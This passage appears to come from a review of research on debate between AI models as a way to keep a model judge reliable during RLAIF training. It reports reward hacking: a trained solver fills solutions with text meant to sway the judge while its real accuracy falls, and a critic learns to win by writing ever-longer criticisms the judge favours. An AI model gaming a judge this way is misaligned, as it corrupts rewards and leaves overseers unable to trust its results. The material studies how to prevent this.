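The proposer kept improving under such a judge because the training compared several attempts at the same problem, so correct solutions only had to receive a higher reward than wrong ones on average. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, only 35% of the judge's verdicts are right. But a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded, so the proposer can learn from these verdicts even though they are too inaccurate to use as grades.

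The researchers treat their results as preliminary. They show results from one random seed per method, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer alone. They also did not test a critic that stays fixed while the proposer learns, so the experiment can't show whether training the critic helped.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems in the other experiment, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models.

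### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on rewards from a model judge. The longer training runs, the more the model may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic can prevent this.

They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. The judge solved about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the larger model did before training, but the larger model soon overtook it.

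The main comparison was with a baseline in which the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate, the same model also played a critic, and the judge read its criticism too. The judge voted eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic could write at most 50, 100 or 150 words.

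Kenton and colleagues measured reward hacking by how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. If the judge accepts *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right answers and *d* wrong ones, then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

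In an invented example, a model gives 70 right and 30 wrong answers both early and late in training.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 24 |
| Average reward | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The reward has risen although the model is no better at mathematics. The judge's falling MCC reveals the problem.

The real baseline followed this pattern, except that the model eventually got worse at mathematics too. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the share of correct answers fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text meant to sway the judge. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

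With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the model kept most of its gains. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems the model had not trained on. The last row is for a model rewarded using the answer key.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but that was only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop training the baseline before its accuracy fell.

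However, debate slowed the training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Some of the stability may therefore come from slower learning rather than from the critic. A baseline trained at the same slow pace would help separate the two effects.

The comparison also pools three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings. The analysis gives debate a 99.9% chance of having the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

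### Weaker judges and stronger incentives

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline exploited this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With that reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. In early tests with the normal judge, the reply had not helped.

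They also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training overrode the instruction, and its accuracy reached about the same peak as before. Training also overrode a good instruction in the usual prompt, which told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it lost points for confirming a solution.

The method's main weakness is that training on the verdict can teach the critic to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to do this unless the rules restrain them. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A word limit prevented this, but it also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error in full.

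Another experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this well. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, because it could recognise errors but had trouble persuading the judge of them.

It is unclear how much the critic needs to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than the baseline, which suggests that both sides must train together. But they cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) in which adding a critic improved accuracy and optimising the critic added little. Gould and colleagues imitated training by choosing the best of many responses, which may explain the difference.

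### A better verdict today and a reliable one after training

Debate that helps a judge can stop helping once the debaters are trained against that judge. Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate with untrained debaters, so the gains they found show how useful existing models' arguments are. Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several speeches, which is a harder test for the judge. But the original model could easily have written any of those speeches, while training can gradually lead a model to arguments it would almost never have tried.

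Suppose one protocol raises a judge's accuracy from 70% to 85% with untrained debaters, but accuracy falls to 60% after the debaters are trained on the verdicts. Another protocol gives 78% both before and after training. The first is better for someone grading answers with existing models, but the second is better for a developer who will use the verdicts as rewards, even though it scores lower before training.

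The developer also needs to check the answers separately from the verdicts. In the 2026 experiment with the weak judge, the solutions improved while the verdicts got worse. That may be acceptable if the only goal is a better solver, but not if people also want to use the trained critic and the judge to check the solver's work.

Checking either one requires questions with known answers, which all these training experiments had. In mathematics, a critic can also often point to a specific error. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Developers most need a judge for those tasks, because they have no answer key.
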